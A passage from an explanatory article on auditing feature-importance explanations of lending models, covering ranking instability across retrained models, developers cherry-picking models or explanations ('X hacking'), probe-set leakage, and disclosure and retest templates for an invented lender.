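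The German Credit dataset, which has 20 features in the version tested, shows another limitation. The first check flagged an applicant's job and telephone ownership, and a comparison of five models confirmed that the order of the two was unstable. Averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 40% to zero. But neither feature was among the top four in the averaged ranking, so their order may hardly matter in a letter that gives only the main reasons. An auditor of such letters should use the extra retraining to check the second and third features, loan duration and credit amount, whose average scores were close, at 0.44 and 0.43.

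The closer two scores are, the more trained models an auditor needs to tell them apart. Caraker and colleagues prove that any method needs at least $\sigma^2/(8\Delta^2)$ models to tell a gap of $\Delta$ from no gap with an error rate of at most one third, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score difference between models. The constant in this bound is loose. With a standard deviation of 0.05 and a gap of 0.02, the bound is less than one model, while their Z-test would need about 36. But whatever the method, halving the gap quadruples the bound.

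Measuring the noise floor can take more computation than comparing seeds. In the invented case, running SHAP 20 times for each of 500 applicants requires 10,000 explanations, while explaining each applicant once with each of the four retrained models requires only 2,000. For image models, retraining takes longer and experts must draw the outlines. An outside auditor cannot feasibly retrain the largest language models repeatedly.

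If money is short, the auditor should give up some claims before giving up any controls. The lender can still make a claim about its current model if the auditor skips retraining, but the auditor needs a noise floor to interpret that model's drift.

### Choosing the result after seeing it

Suppose a bad explanation has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck. If a developer runs eight independent tests and reports the best result, the explanation has a 57% chance of passing at least one. Real tests are related, so the exact figure will differ, but the developer still has an incentive to run many tests and report the best result. The developer can also search over explainers, seeds, probe cases and models.

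*X Hacking* (2024) describes the search over models. Someone decides what the explanation should show, trains many models with defensible settings and picks an accurate one whose SHAP scores fit. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a measure of how much room there is for this:

$$\mathrm{XHack} = 1 - \max_j \frac{\text{near-best models with feature } j \text{ in their top } k}{\text{all near-best models}}$$

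An XHack score of 0 can still leave room for manipulation, although they interpret it as leaving none. If all five of the lender's models had income among their top five features, the score would be 0. The other four features could still differ, so a lender who wanted to avoid mentioning postcode could choose a model without it in the top five. An auditor would learn more from the share of models that have each sensitive feature in their top five.

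Woźnica and colleagues compared AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that automatically train many models, on 28 datasets. They found that H2O gave users more room to choose a convenient explanation. Part of the difference may come from the explanation methods, because the researchers used permutation importance for every AutoGluon model but a different method for H2O's deep-learning models.

A provider can also pick the explanation it prefers and then choose a criterion that justifies it. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender tells a woman it refused that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have been accepted if she had been recorded as male. The lender says it prefers explanations with fewer changes, so it should have given her the second explanation. But it could hide that it had selected the first by switching to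 another respectable criterion that ranks the first one higher.

Quality scores often can't reveal this kind of selection. Hinns and colleagues compared a method that could change any feature with a version that couldn't change sensitive ones, using different seeds for the model and the explainer. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted version changed fewer features on average, so it looked better. Reproducing the provider's run shows that the stated procedure can produce the explanation, but not whether the provider tried 50 other seeds first.

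The best protection is to make the choices early and have someone other than the developer keep the record. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring random seeds in advance and stating the computing budget as a number of evaluations, because a time limit gives different results on different hardware. An auditor may add a test later if something unexpected appears, but the report should mark that test as unplanned.

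The sealed probe set also needs protection, because exact answers can reveal hidden labels. In *AuditLock* (2026), which concerns audits of synthetic data, precise answers to 120 queries were enough to recover all 200 hidden labels. An auditor who lets a developer fix problems and try again should therefore give coarse results, limit attempts and use new cases for the final test.

### Reporting an unstable ranking

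Caraker and colleagues offer a short disclosure template for features that swap ranks. The auditor lists the correlated features, the correlation threshold used to group them, and the estimated flip rate, and advises readers to treat the features as interchangeable contributors. The auditor then states that the ranking between groups is stable. A longer version adds the group's total attribution and its share of the whole.

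For the invented lender, an adapted version might read:

> Income, debt-to-income ratio and available credit form a correlated group (correlations above 0.5). In the deployed model, income has the highest average importance of the three. In two of the four retrained models, debt-to-income ratio ranked above income. The group as a whole ranked first in all five models. These results apply to version 3 of the model and to SHAP with the settings listed below.

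This version leaves out "interchangeable" because an applicant may be able to pay off a debt but not raise their income, even if the features may be interchangeable to someone building a model. It also reports counts because "50%" would overstate the evidence from four retrained models.

The template describes average importance over many applicants. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings for individual applicants are, on average, at least as unstable, so a lender that sends individual letters should also report the top-5 overlap.

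The auditor's report should end with conditions for a retest. For this lender, any new model version or change to SHAP's software or background cases would require new explanations for the probe set. If the new version's overlap with the approved one fell below the lowest of the ten values already measured, the lender would have to pause the release until the auditor had repeated the faithfulness test. The auditor would also repeat the test if the lender added a feature or started lending to a new group of customers, even if the overlap stayed high.
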